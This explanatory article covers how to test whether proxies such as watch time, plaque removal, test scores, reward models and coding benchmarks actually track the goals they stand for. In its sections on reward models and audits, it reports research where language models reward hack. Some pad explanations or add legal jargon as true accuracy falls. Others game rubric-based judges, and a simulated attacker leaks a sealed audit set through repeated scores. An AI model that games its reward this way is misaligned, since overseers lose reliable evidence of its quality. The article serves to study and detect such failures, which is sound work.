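People often estimate the strength of a chain by multiplying the correlations of its links. This is correct if *p* is zero, meaning that clicks provide no further information about retention once you know how much someone watches. In a longer chain, the same must hold at every step. Even then, five links of 0.9 give an overall correlation of only 0.59, and it could be much lower if the assumption fails.

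| Number of links of 0.9 | Product rule | Lowest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.23 |
| 5 | 0.59 | −0.63 |

The lowest values are extreme cases. *When is correlation transitive?* argues that if two links are positive and the variables are in some sense typical, the end-to-end correlation tends to be positive too. With two links of 0.7, the end-to-end correlation is negative only about 2 percent of the time if *p* is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1.

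But the variables in a proxy chain may not be typical, because someone chose them and then worked to raise them. An engineer who searches for whatever gets clicks will eventually find clickbait. It brings in viewing from people who then like the service less than others who watch as much, which makes *p* negative. The product rule is a reasonable first guess for a chain that nobody has optimised, but most chains that need testing have been optimised.

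### The surrogate paradox

A chain of proxies can fail even when every link is causal. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) introduced the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment has a positive effect on the proxy and the proxy has a positive effect on the goal, but the treatment has a negative effect on the goal.

Suppose the new ranking favours shows with broad appeal. Casual viewers, who make up 60 percent of subscribers, watch 2 more hours a week, and each extra hour raises their loyalty by 0.1 points. The other 40 percent are enthusiasts, who find fewer shows they like and watch 1 hour less a week. Each hour lost lowers their loyalty by 1 point.

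| | Effect on viewing (hours) | Loyalty per hour | Effect on loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual viewers (60%) | +2 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Enthusiasts (40%) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | +0.8 | 0.46 | −0.28 |

Extra viewing makes everyone more loyal, and the ranking increases viewing on average. An analyst who multiplies the two averages predicts a gain of 0.8 × 0.46, or about 0.37 points. Loyalty actually falls by 0.28 points, because

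average effect on the goal = average effect on the proxy × average effect of the proxy on the goal + covariance of the two effects.

The covariance is about −0.65 because the ranking increases viewing among people for whom viewing has little effect on the goal and reduces it among those for whom the effect is large. If the ranking's effect on viewing or viewing's effect on the goal were the same for everyone, the covariance would be zero and multiplying the two average effects would give the right answer.

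VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, shows that the paradox can arise in only three ways, which can also occur together.

An intervention can affect the goal directly, without going through the proxy. The heart-rhythm drugs probably killed patients this way. A ranking could also add 2 hours of viewing, worth a point each, but lose 3 points by slowing down the app.

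*The proxy and the goal have a common cause.* Suppose subscribers watch one hour for each unit of keenness, and their loyalty equals twice their keenness minus half their hours of viewing. Loyalty is then 1.5 times viewing hours, so the two are perfectly correlated. But a ranking that gets everyone to watch 2 more hours without changing their keenness lowers loyalty by one point.

*Effects differ between people*, as they do for the casual viewers and enthusiasts.

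Chen and colleagues built an example in which a drug for irregular heartbeats affects survival only through the proxy, heart rhythm, and the surrogate paradox still occurs. Yin, Liu and colleagues give numbers for this example in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016). Patients in the example differ in a hidden trait that affects both their heart rhythm and their survival.

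| | Without the trait (30%) | With the trait (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good rhythm, untreated | 98% | 2% |
| Good rhythm, treated | 79% | 99% |
| Survival with bad rhythm | 0% | 98% |
| Survival with good rhythm | 98% | 99% |

On average, the drug raises the share of patients with a good rhythm by 62.2 percentage points, and a good rhythm raises survival by 30.1 points. Yet the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points, because it fixes the rhythm of patients nearly all of whom would have survived anyway, and disrupts the rhythm of some who need a good one to survive. Yin and colleagues show that if rhythm and survival had no hidden common cause, the drug's effect on survival would be the product of the two effects, here a gain of 18.7 points.

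### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Chen and colleagues call a proxy a *consistent surrogate* if positive effects on both links ensure a positive effect on the goal. They give conditions for this, but Yin and colleagues object that nobody can test the conditions because they involve the hidden common cause. VanderWeele's result is difficult to apply for a similar reason. An investigator can exclude the paradox by ruling out all three routes, but this requires knowledge of how the intervention works as well as data.

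Wang and Taylor proposed conditions in 2002 that are easier to check. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) sets out a version of them:

1. Within each group, people with higher values of the proxy do at least as well on the goal, on average.
2. Whatever level of the proxy you pick, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated people exceed it.
3. Among people with the same value of the proxy, those who had the treatment do at least as well on the goal as those who didn't.

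Together these conditions rule out harm on average. Suppose the untreated group's proxy values are raised to match the treated group's, as condition 2 allows. Condition 1 implies that this can't lower the group's average on the goal. Suppose the untreated group's relationship between proxy and goal is then replaced with the treated group's. Condition 3 implies that this can't lower the average either, and the result is the treated group's actual average.

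A higher average is not enough to meet Condition 2. If all subscribers would watch 5 hours a week without the new ranking, and the ranking moves casual viewers to 7 hours and enthusiasts to 4, the average rises but the share who watch more than 4.5 hours falls from 100 to 60 percent. The service could see this warning in its viewing data within weeks if someone looked at the whole distribution.

Testing conditions 1 and 3 requires a study that measured the goal. *Group Sequential Testing of a Treatment Effect Using a Surrogate Marker* (2024) says that investigators can explore such conditions with available data "to some extent". In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a proxy can violate them without causing harm. They also note that a new study that measures only the proxy can't show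 whether conditions 1 and 3 still hold, so they propose measuring how much the old relationship between the proxy and the goal could change before the treatment became harmful.

Yin and colleagues offer a different test for yes-or-no outcomes, which assumes that the treatment acts only through the proxy and requires an estimate of the proxy's causal effect on the goal. One way to pass is for that effect to exceed the share of treated people with a bad proxy value plus the share of untreated people with good values of both proxy and goal. In the heart-rhythm example, those shares are 7.0 and 30.2 percent, so the effect would have to exceed 37.2 points. The effect is 30.1 points, and the alternative threshold is even higher, so the test correctly fails to clear the drug even though the effect is positive.

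All these conditions concern averages. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) bounds the share of people whom a treatment could harm on the goal, given bounds on the share harmed at each link. No trial can count those people directly, because nobody is both treated and untreated. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, therefore assume the worst pairing of treated and untreated outcomes that the data allow and that they consider plausible. If the proxy could mislead under that assumption, their method shrinks its weight towards zero, which is safe but can discard a useful proxy.

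### Aducanumab

Several Alzheimer's drugs rely on a chain of proxies that starts with plaque, clumps of a protein called amyloid beta in the brain. The drugs remove plaque, which should reduce damage to nerve cells and so slow the loss of memory and thinking. Trials often measure that loss with the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale based on interviews with the patient and someone who knows the patient well. The CDR-SB score is in turn a proxy for how long people can manage their own lives.

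Biogen ran two large trials of aducanumab, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in 2019 when an interim analysis suggested they would fail. In June 2021 the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval because it reduced plaque. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues published the full trial results in 2022. The drug reduced plaque in both trials, but patients on the high dose declined 22 percent less than patients on placebo in EMERGE, a difference of 0.39 points, and 2 percent more in ENGAGE. Hsiao and colleagues simplify this history when they write that later results revealed no effect on patients and that Biogen then withdrew the drug.

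So the drug reduced plaque in both trials but appeared to benefit patients in only one. About a third of patients on the high dose also developed brain swelling, often without symptoms, a direct effect of the drug that plaque measurements would not reveal. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or efficacy, and ended the confirmatory trial before it could settle whether the drug benefits patients.

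Removing plaque may still be useful despite this case. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes it, slowed decline by 27 percent in a later trial, or 0.45 points on an 18-point rating scale. That supports the chain for lecanemab up to the rating scale. Doctors still disagree about the link that matters most to patients and families, which is whether they would notice a difference that small.

### Teachers, test scores and earnings

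School systems that judge teachers by test scores also rely on a chain of proxies. A teacher's *value added* is how much better her pupils score than their earlier results and backgrounds would predict. The scores stand for learning, and learning is supposed to help pupils as adults.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff compared the two ends of a chain, teachers' value added and pupils' adult outcomes, in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014), which linked school records to tax records for more than a million children. Pupils who spent a single year with a teacher one standard deviation better on value added earned about 1.3 percent more at age 28 and were more likely to go to college.

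The middle of the chain looked much worse. About half of the gain in test scores remained after one year, and only about a quarter after three. An analyst who tested the links in order might have concluded from this that good teachers make little lasting difference.

One explanation is that part of the benefit comes through something test scores don't measure. Jackson (2018), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, found that teachers' effects on behaviour, such as absences and suspensions, predicted high school completion better than their effects on scores did. The two kinds of effect were only weakly related, so a school that keeps only the teachers who raise scores will lose some who help pupils in other ways.

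The end-to-end result is also uncertain because teachers weren't randomly assigned. Rothstein (2017) reproduced the analysis with data from North Carolina and found that the long-run results depended on which other differences between pupils he adjusted for. He concluded that these results couldn't support strong claims. Better evidence comes from Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee that randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers to classrooms. Chetty and colleagues reported in 2011 that pupils in classrooms with higher scores went on to earn more, although the score gains again faded. But classrooms differ in their pupils as well as their teachers, so STAR supports the chain more firmly for good classrooms than for good teachers.

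### How to test a chain

The first step is to draw the chain from the quantity people optimise to the goal, including the steps that seem too obvious to mention. Kane's list of inferences is a useful check for missing steps. The diagram should also include an arrow for every way the intervention could reach the goal without passing through the next proxy, and a note of anything that could influence two quantities at once.

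Next, grade the evidence for each link, using the same population and the same kind of intervention throughout. The streaming service's chain might look like this:

| Link | Best evidence | Same people? | Same intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted clicks to actual clicks | 40 experiments on rankings | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks to viewing | 12 experiments on cover images | No, long-standing subscribers | No |
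| Viewing to retention | Billing records | Yes | No intervention at all |

Mismatches like these are easy to miss when each row cites a respectable study. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) includes a simulated case in which a proxy meets the statistical requirements within the new experiment, but the prediction is still biased because the proxy and goal were related differently in the old data.

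A decision about treatment depends on how well a treatment's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the goal, so the evidence for a link must also compare those effects. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* cites an analysis of 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. The effects on tumour response and on survival correlated at only 0.57, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.89, even though cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than patients whose tumours don't.

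The weakest link is the one most likely to reverse the decision, which may not be the one with the lowest correlation. For the streaming service, it is the link from viewing to retention. Nobody has changed viewing and measured the effect on retention, so more experiments on predicted clicks would add almost nothing.

Finally, at least one test should run end to end, changing the first proxy and measuring the goal. This takes a lot of people because effects shrink along a chain. If a new ranking raises clicks by 0.2 standard deviations and each of the two remaining links passes on half of the effect, retention rises by 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect needs about 400 people per group for clicks and about 6,300 for retention. A company can test a year's changes together by keeping a random group on last year's ranking and comparing it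 with everyone who received the changes.

The two approaches miss different problems.

| Problem | Testing each link | Testing end to end |
|---|---|---|
| A side effect bypasses the proxies | Misses it | Includes it in the result |
| The links hold for different people | Misses it unless someone compares the groups | Includes it in the result |
| One link is broken | Locates it | Shows only that the chain failed |
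| The benefit takes another route | Makes the intervention look useless | Finds the benefit but not the route |
| Benefit and harm cancel out | Can reveal the benefit | Shows no effect |

Success at the end of a chain can therefore make a proxy look more reliable than it is. Hsiao and colleagues describe the diabetes drug Jardiance, which the FDA approved because it lowered blood glucose and which later proved to reduce cardiovascular deaths. That result is good evidence for Jardiance but much weaker evidence for glucose as a proxy, because Jardiance also affects the kidneys and fluid balance, and another diabetes drug, rosiglitazone, lowered glucose while increasing cardiovascular events.

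When tests of the individual links disagree with an end-to-end test about an intervention, the end-to-end test should decide whether to use it, provided that test is sound and large enough. If the link tests predict that a ranking will raise retention by half a point and a year-long experiment shows that retention fell by half a point, the service should withdraw the ranking. The link tests can then help engineers find out whether the clicks led to the wrong kind of viewing, the viewing didn't make people stay, or the ranking drove people away in some other way.

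## Testing whether the relation survives optimisation and new settings

Suppose the streaming service has finished its year-long experiment, and a ranking that added 10 minutes of viewing also raised retention by half a point. Engineers now want to tune the ranking until it adds 30 minutes, and managers want to launch it in Brazil. The experiment covered neither the extra tuning nor Brazilian subscribers. Before relying on watch time for either plan, the service has to measure retention again under the new conditions.

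### Reward models

AI developers face the first problem whenever they train a language model on human preferences. People can't rate every answer the model writes during training, so developers train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then optimise the language model to score highly on the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens to the goal as this optimisation continues.

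Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people because the experiment needed a huge number of ratings. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels to serve as proxies, then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. *Reinforcement learning* trains the language model itself to write answers with higher proxy scores.

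They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which is larger the further the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

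reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which requires choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero when *d* is 5. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to get that far, a practical limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

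Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point only made it stop moving sooner during training, and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

The main weakness is that the gold score came from a model, so the experiment measured how far a small model's scores depart from a larger one's. If both models gave high scores to confident but false answers, the experiment would have counted those answers as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the gap between the labels and what people really want.

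Some later work has the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, but it used GPT-4's verdicts as the goal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. If this relation held exactly, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by only about 25 percent.

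### Experiments with checkable outcomes

In some tasks a program can compute the goal exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action. The policies covered 124,416 possible situations, few enough for the researchers to work out which features of each situation determined the decision. They could therefore give every explanation a true score for citing those features and no others.

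In one experiment, researchers trained a model on flawed scores and tracked the true score. One flawed score checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three mattered. The flawed score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871, so the model could learn the task.

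A score that rewarded only the correct decision reached its maximum almost immediately, leaving the model nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps. Another score couldn't distinguish between a few closely related features, but this flaw did no harm.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure before training. They wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each score rated the worse of two higher. The score that ignored padding made this mistake 21 percent of the time, and the one that checked only the decision did no better than chance. They also checked whether the score tended to be too high, and ran a short trial to see whether it soon reached its maximum. These checks can reject a bad proxy with little effort, but they couldn't reliably predict the size of the damage, which varied between setups.

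Accuracy can start to fall very early in training, even as the proxy reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with known answers. On a sample of 84 questions, the model got 42 right at training step 15, 37 at step 30 and 28 at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. Across a set of 320 questions, training lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

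Imperfect proxies don't always do harm. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) rewarded a small model only for putting its maths answers in the right format. The model did so 97 percent of the time, and its accuracy still improved by a third as much as with a reward for correct answers. When the model was rewarded for correct answers but 10 percent of the verdicts were reversed at random, it kept 99 percent of the possible gain. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks answers in the right order, so using it to choose between them can't worsen performance on the goal.

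Human ratings can also confirm a gain. In *Z-Reward* (2026), annotators who didn't know which model had produced each image preferred the optimised model's images to the original's by a net 41.3 percent. But the comparison covered only the start and end of training, so an intermediate version might have been better.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the human curve before any optimisation. They use data sets in which several people rated each summary, story or translation. For a KL divergence of *K*, the forecast gain in human ratings is

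*A*√*K* + *BK*.

*A* is larger when the proxy and the ratings are more strongly correlated. *B* corrects for what happens as selection favours the highest-scoring items, and a negative *B* means the gain is starting to level off. The forecasts were more accurate than those that used *A* alone.

However, Choi and colleagues tested the forecasts only up to *K* = 0.1, which is less than the 0.19 that comes from keeping the better of two random answers. In a real training run, the gain was about half of what the theory's ideal form of optimisation would have achieved, and a model did the scoring. The forecasts may help with gentle optimisation, but anyone who optimises harder has to measure the goal along the way.

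### Raising the pressure in steps

All these experiments suggest the same test:

1. Choose several levels of optimisation, from none to somewhat more than the system will use.
2. At each level, draw new cases from the people and tasks the system will serve, and record the proxy for all of them.
3. Measure the goal on a random sample of those cases. If people do the rating, don't tell them which level they are looking at.
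4. Stop increasing the pressure when the goal stops improving, and confirm the chosen level on new cases.

The warning sign is that the goal levels off or falls while the proxy keeps rising. A growing gap between the two isn't enough reason to stop optimising, since random error in the proxy alone can widen it.

The streaming service can't wait a year between steps, but it can test all the levels at once on separate groups of new subscribers. Here are some invented results with 150,000 people in each group.

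| Weight of predicted watch time in the ranking | Extra minutes a day | Change in one-year retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 6 | +0.4 points |
| 50% | 10 | +0.6 points |
| 75% | 13 | +0.5 points |
| 100% | 15 | +0.1 points |

The margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 0.35 points. The service can tell that a weight of 100 percent is worse than 50 percent, but not which of the three middle settings is best. A weight of 25 or 50 percent would be a sensible choice, since 75 percent is closer to the decline and has no clear advantage.

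For best-of-n sampling, one set of rated answers is enough to estimate the average human rating at each n up to the size of the set. OpenAI describes a method that considers every possible subset of n answers. Suppose four answers, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, have human ratings of 3, 5, 8 and 4. They form six pairs, and best-of-2 selects the answer with the higher proxy score from each. It selects the top-scoring answer three times, the next twice and the next once, so the average rating is (3 × 4 + 2 × 8 + 1 × 5)/6 = 5.5. The averages for best-of-1, best-of-3 and best-of-4 are 5, 5 and 4, so the rating peaks at best-of-2. A real test would average these results over many prompts.

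OpenAI reported that in the settings it had studied by then, such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 before performance on the goal began to fall. This figure is not a general limit. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the figure doesn't carry over even between methods.

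The test cases need to be as hard as the ones the system will face. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used an automatic verifier to guide a model's search for solutions. The search did better than repeated sampling when there were few samples, but lost its advantage as the number grew. This failure was worse on difficult problems and on problems unlike those in the training data, so a test on easy problems would have understated it.

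Developers often use a stronger AI judge in place of the goal because human ratings are expensive. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical experiment in which the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. Developers can use a result like this to choose which versions to send to human raters. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges using the training rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. A stronger judge won't help if the rubric it uses leaves out the problem.

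### Early stopping and the choice of baseline

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a goal can rise at first and then fall. An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose engineers can fill one unit of space on a home page with well-made shows (*x*) and cliffhangers (*y*), where

watch time = *x* + 2*y* and satisfaction = 2*x* + 0.5*y*.

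The page starts empty. The most direct way to raise watch time is to add two cliffhangers for every well-made show, which also raises satisfaction. Once the page is full, watch time is 1.67 and satisfaction is 1, and engineers can raise watch time further only by replacing well-made shows with cliffhangers. Replacing them all raises watch time to 2 but lowers satisfaction to 0.5.

Karwowski and colleagues treat the proxy and the goal as two directions in the space of the system's possible behaviours. If the angle between them is below 90 degrees, moving straight towards a higher proxy score also improves performance on the goal. But the system eventually reaches a limit, such as a full page, and has to turn. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction and can take it away from the goal.

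They derive an early-stopping method that provably avoids the fall. For example, suppose the home page's engineers know only that the direction of satisfaction is within 50 degrees of the direction of watch time. A change is then certain to improve satisfaction only if it is less than 40 degrees from the direction of watch time. Filling the page follows that direction exactly, but swapping the shows is 72 degrees away, so the engineers should stop when the page is full.

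A stopping rule like this is cautious and may stop optimisation that would still have helped. It also needs a limit on the angle, which nobody can get from the proxy alone. In simulations with small artificial worlds and randomly generated goals, Karwowski and colleagues found that performance on the goal fell from its peak in 19.3 percent of experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the goals, so a developer can't use it to estimate how likely a fall is in practice.

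A developer also has to decide what counts as failure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines *reward hacking* relative to a *base policy*, an existing way of behaving under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is correlated with short commutes under typical human driving. A policy optimised for speed is reward hacking if commutes end up longer than with human drivers.

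By this definition, the model that padded its explanations was reward hacking, because its true score fell below its starting point, but the model rewarded only for formatting was not, because its accuracy rose. Comparing with the baseline shows whether optimisation left things worse than doing nothing, but not whether earlier gains have been lost. If the streaming service's gain falls from 0.6 points to 0.1, it is still above the baseline, so it should also compare each version with the best earlier one to detect the loss.

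### Estimating the goal from a small audit

Measuring the goal at every step would be too expensive if each measurement needed thousands of human ratings. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to combine a large number of proxy scores with a small number of direct measurements. The estimate is

average proxy score on all cases + average of (goal − proxy) on the audited cases.

Suppose an AI judge approves 80 percent of 10,000 answers. People check a random 200 of the 10,000. They reject 33 that the judge approved and approve 3 that it rejected. Their approval rate is therefore (33 − 3)/200 = 0.15 lower than the judge's on the same 200 answers, and the estimated share of good answers among all 10,000 is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

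The differences between the human and AI verdicts have a standard deviation of about 0.4. Dividing by √200 gives a standard error of 0.028. The sampling error in the 10,000 proxy scores is only about 0.004, so the combined standard error is still just under 0.03. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.71.

The 200 human verdicts alone would give a standard error of about 0.034, so the judge adds about as much information as 80 more human checks. A worse judge could add noise instead. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.6, the combined estimate would have a standard error of 0.042, and the developers would do better to use the human verdicts alone.

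The audited cases must be a random sample of the cases the estimate covers. If developers audit only answers that users complained about, they will overestimate the shortfall. They also need new checks at each level of optimisation, because the 0.15 may not hold once the system has changed.

An audit of 200 cases can also miss a real decline. The difference between two versions, each with its own 200 checks, has a standard error of 0.04, so the developers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of about 11 percentage points but would usually miss a fall of 5. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point fall would require about 1,100 checks per version.

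### Taking the relation to a new setting

The service may want to launch in Brazil before it has a year of Brazilian data. It can at least correct for a different mix of subscribers. Suppose that 10 extra minutes raise retention by 0.8 points among people under 30 and by 0.2 points among older people. At home, where half of subscribers are under 30, the average gain is 0.5 points. If only a fifth of Brazilian subscribers are under 30, the expected gain there is 0.32 points.

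Liu and colleagues include a more sophisticated version of this adjustment in their cautious measure of a proxy's value. They use baseline characteristics from the new population and assume that the proxy and the goal behave the same way in both places among people who share those characteristics. That assumption may be false because young Brazilians, for example, might have a cheaper rival service to switch to.

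The resilience measures of Hsiao and colleagues allow for changes in the relation between the proxy and the goal. Suppose a new ranking adds 10 minutes of viewing in Brazil, and the old relation predicts that this will make viewers 0.5 percentage points more likely to stay. The gain disappears if Brazilians with the new ranking are 0.5 percentage points less likely to stay than Brazilians with the old ranking who watch the same amount. If the difference is larger, the new ranking makes viewers less likely to stay overall.

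Their method generates many possible relations for the new study, all within some distance of the old one, and calculates the effect on the goal under each. It then gives three results:

- *Resilience probability:* the share of these possibilities in which the treatment does harm. Despite the name, a high value is bad.
- *Resilience bound:* a low estimate of the effect on the goal. If it is negative, harm is a realistic possibility.
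- *Resilience set:* the possible relations for which the bound stays above a level the analyst has chosen.

If the possible effects in the Brazilian example follow a normal distribution centred on 0.5 points, that distribution's 5th percentile can serve as the bound.

| Standard deviation of possible effects | Resilience probability | Resilience bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 2% | +0.09 points |
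| 0.5 points | 16% | −0.32 points |
| 1 point | 31% | −1.14 points |

The answer depends heavily on how much the relation is likely to vary, which an analyst can't estimate from a single old study. Hsiao and colleagues apply the method to two HIV trials and require the analyst to choose the amount of variation. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, instead estimate it from several completed studies and apply their version to schizophrenia trials. The streaming service could do the same if it had run long experiments in several countries.

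The newer method still assumes that the new study resembles the old ones. It also models the treated and untreated groups separately, as if their changes were unrelated. If Brazilians are quicker to cancel in general, retention will be lower in both groups, but the ranking's effect may be the same as elsewhere. The method could then exaggerate the risk. If the relation varies independently in each group with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a change with a predicted gain of 0.5 points has a 24 percent chance of being harmful, compared with zero if the two groups always shift by the same amount.

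### Keeping the audit independent

Using audit results to improve the system makes the audit less informative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that developers adjusted an AI judge until it agreed with human labels on 80 percent of 15 software directories. On the full set of 54, the judge agreed on 51.9 percent. If the 54 included the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41 percent.

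Choosing the version with the best audit result causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose that 50 versions are equally good and developers audit each one separately, with a standard error of 0.03. The best result will be about 0.07 too high on average, by luck alone. Auditing that version again on new cases removes this error.

Training rankings to pass the audit is worse than using the audit to reject them. Suppose that 20 percent of candidate rankings are good, and that the audit passes 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. If the service throws away the rankings that fail, 69 percent of the rest will be good. But if engineers adjust each failed ranking until it passes, and the adjustments don't improve the ranking, every ranking will pass and only 20 percent will be good.

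Repeatedly giving a system its score on an audit set can leak too much information about the set, even if the system sees nothing else. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) simulated an attacker that saw only its score on a fixed audit set. In all 20 runs, its apparent improvement exceeded its real improvement by more than their theoretical limit for an audit that has not leaked. The excess stayed within that limit when they drew a fresh subsample for each score, rounded the scores, or released a score only once.

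Mittal and Gupta also show why rewards for audit results must count losses as well as gains. If a team earns a bonus when audited retention rises but loses nothing when it falls, the team can earn bonuses indefinitely by repeatedly making the service worse and then repairing it.

An audit can also become less useful because the system has improved. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied maths answers that had to be both correct and properly formatted. They tested a format checker by measuring how often it scored a successful answer above a failed one. This figure fell from 92 percent to 51 percent, close to chance, as the model learned to format 98 percent of its answers properly. The checker still recognised badly formatted answers almost perfectly, but nearly all the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format, which a format checker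 cannot detect.

If developers retrained the checker on the new answers, its training data would contain hardly any formatting mistakes. In a test with heart recordings, Cieślak and Łubiński found that this kind of retraining made a checker worse at catching failures from other systems. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented this. An audit therefore needs both a random sample to estimate how well the system is doing now and a permanent collection of known failures to test whether each checker still works.

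As well as auditing on a schedule, the service should repeat the audit before using more optimisation than it has tested, and after any change to the proxy, the kind of intervention or the people it serves. Between such changes, how often to audit depends on how fast performance on the goal could fall. In the legal experiment, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points in 15 training steps. Keeping the loss to 5 points or less would have required a check about every seven steps, with far more than 84 questions each time.

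Developers can also use new human ratings to retrain the proxy. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds *βd* log *k* to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings diminishing gains.

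The service can't test the proxy on the same ratings it used to retrain it. If it interviews 400 new subscribers each month about whether their viewing was worth the time, it could give the engineers the ratings from a random half of the interviews and withhold the rest until they finish tuning.

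## A full audit worked through: coding scores as a measure of useful software

When AI developers release a model, they often report how many programming problems it solved, as judged by automated tests. From 2024 the standard benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code as it was before the problem was fixed. It then writes its own fix without seeing the tests. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that the rest of the code still works. The fix counts as a success only if it passes all of them.

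People use the resulting score to rank models, to forecast what AI will be able to do, and to predict its economic value. If the goal is useful software, the proxy chain looks like this:

1. The code passes the tests.
2. It correctly solves the problem.
3. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a project, would accept it.
4. The software reaches a release.
5. People use it.

Ciani's scale for surrogate endpoints can be used to grade each link. A link is at level 1 if randomised experiments show matching effects, level 2 if there is a consistent association, and level 3 if the link is only plausible.

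### From passing tests to a correct solution

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138.

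In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for something the description left out. In one case, the original fix dealt with three reported issues and the tests covered all three, but the model got a description of only one. The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

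The figure of 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI reviewed. OpenAI chose problems that a good model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason a good model fails. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 percent of all 500. That is probably close to the overall rate for faults that make a problem nearly impossible, because o3 consistently solved the 362 problems that nobody reviewed. But the sample was badly suited to finding tests so weak that wrong answers pass. A model would pass problems with such tests every time, so most of them would be among those 362.

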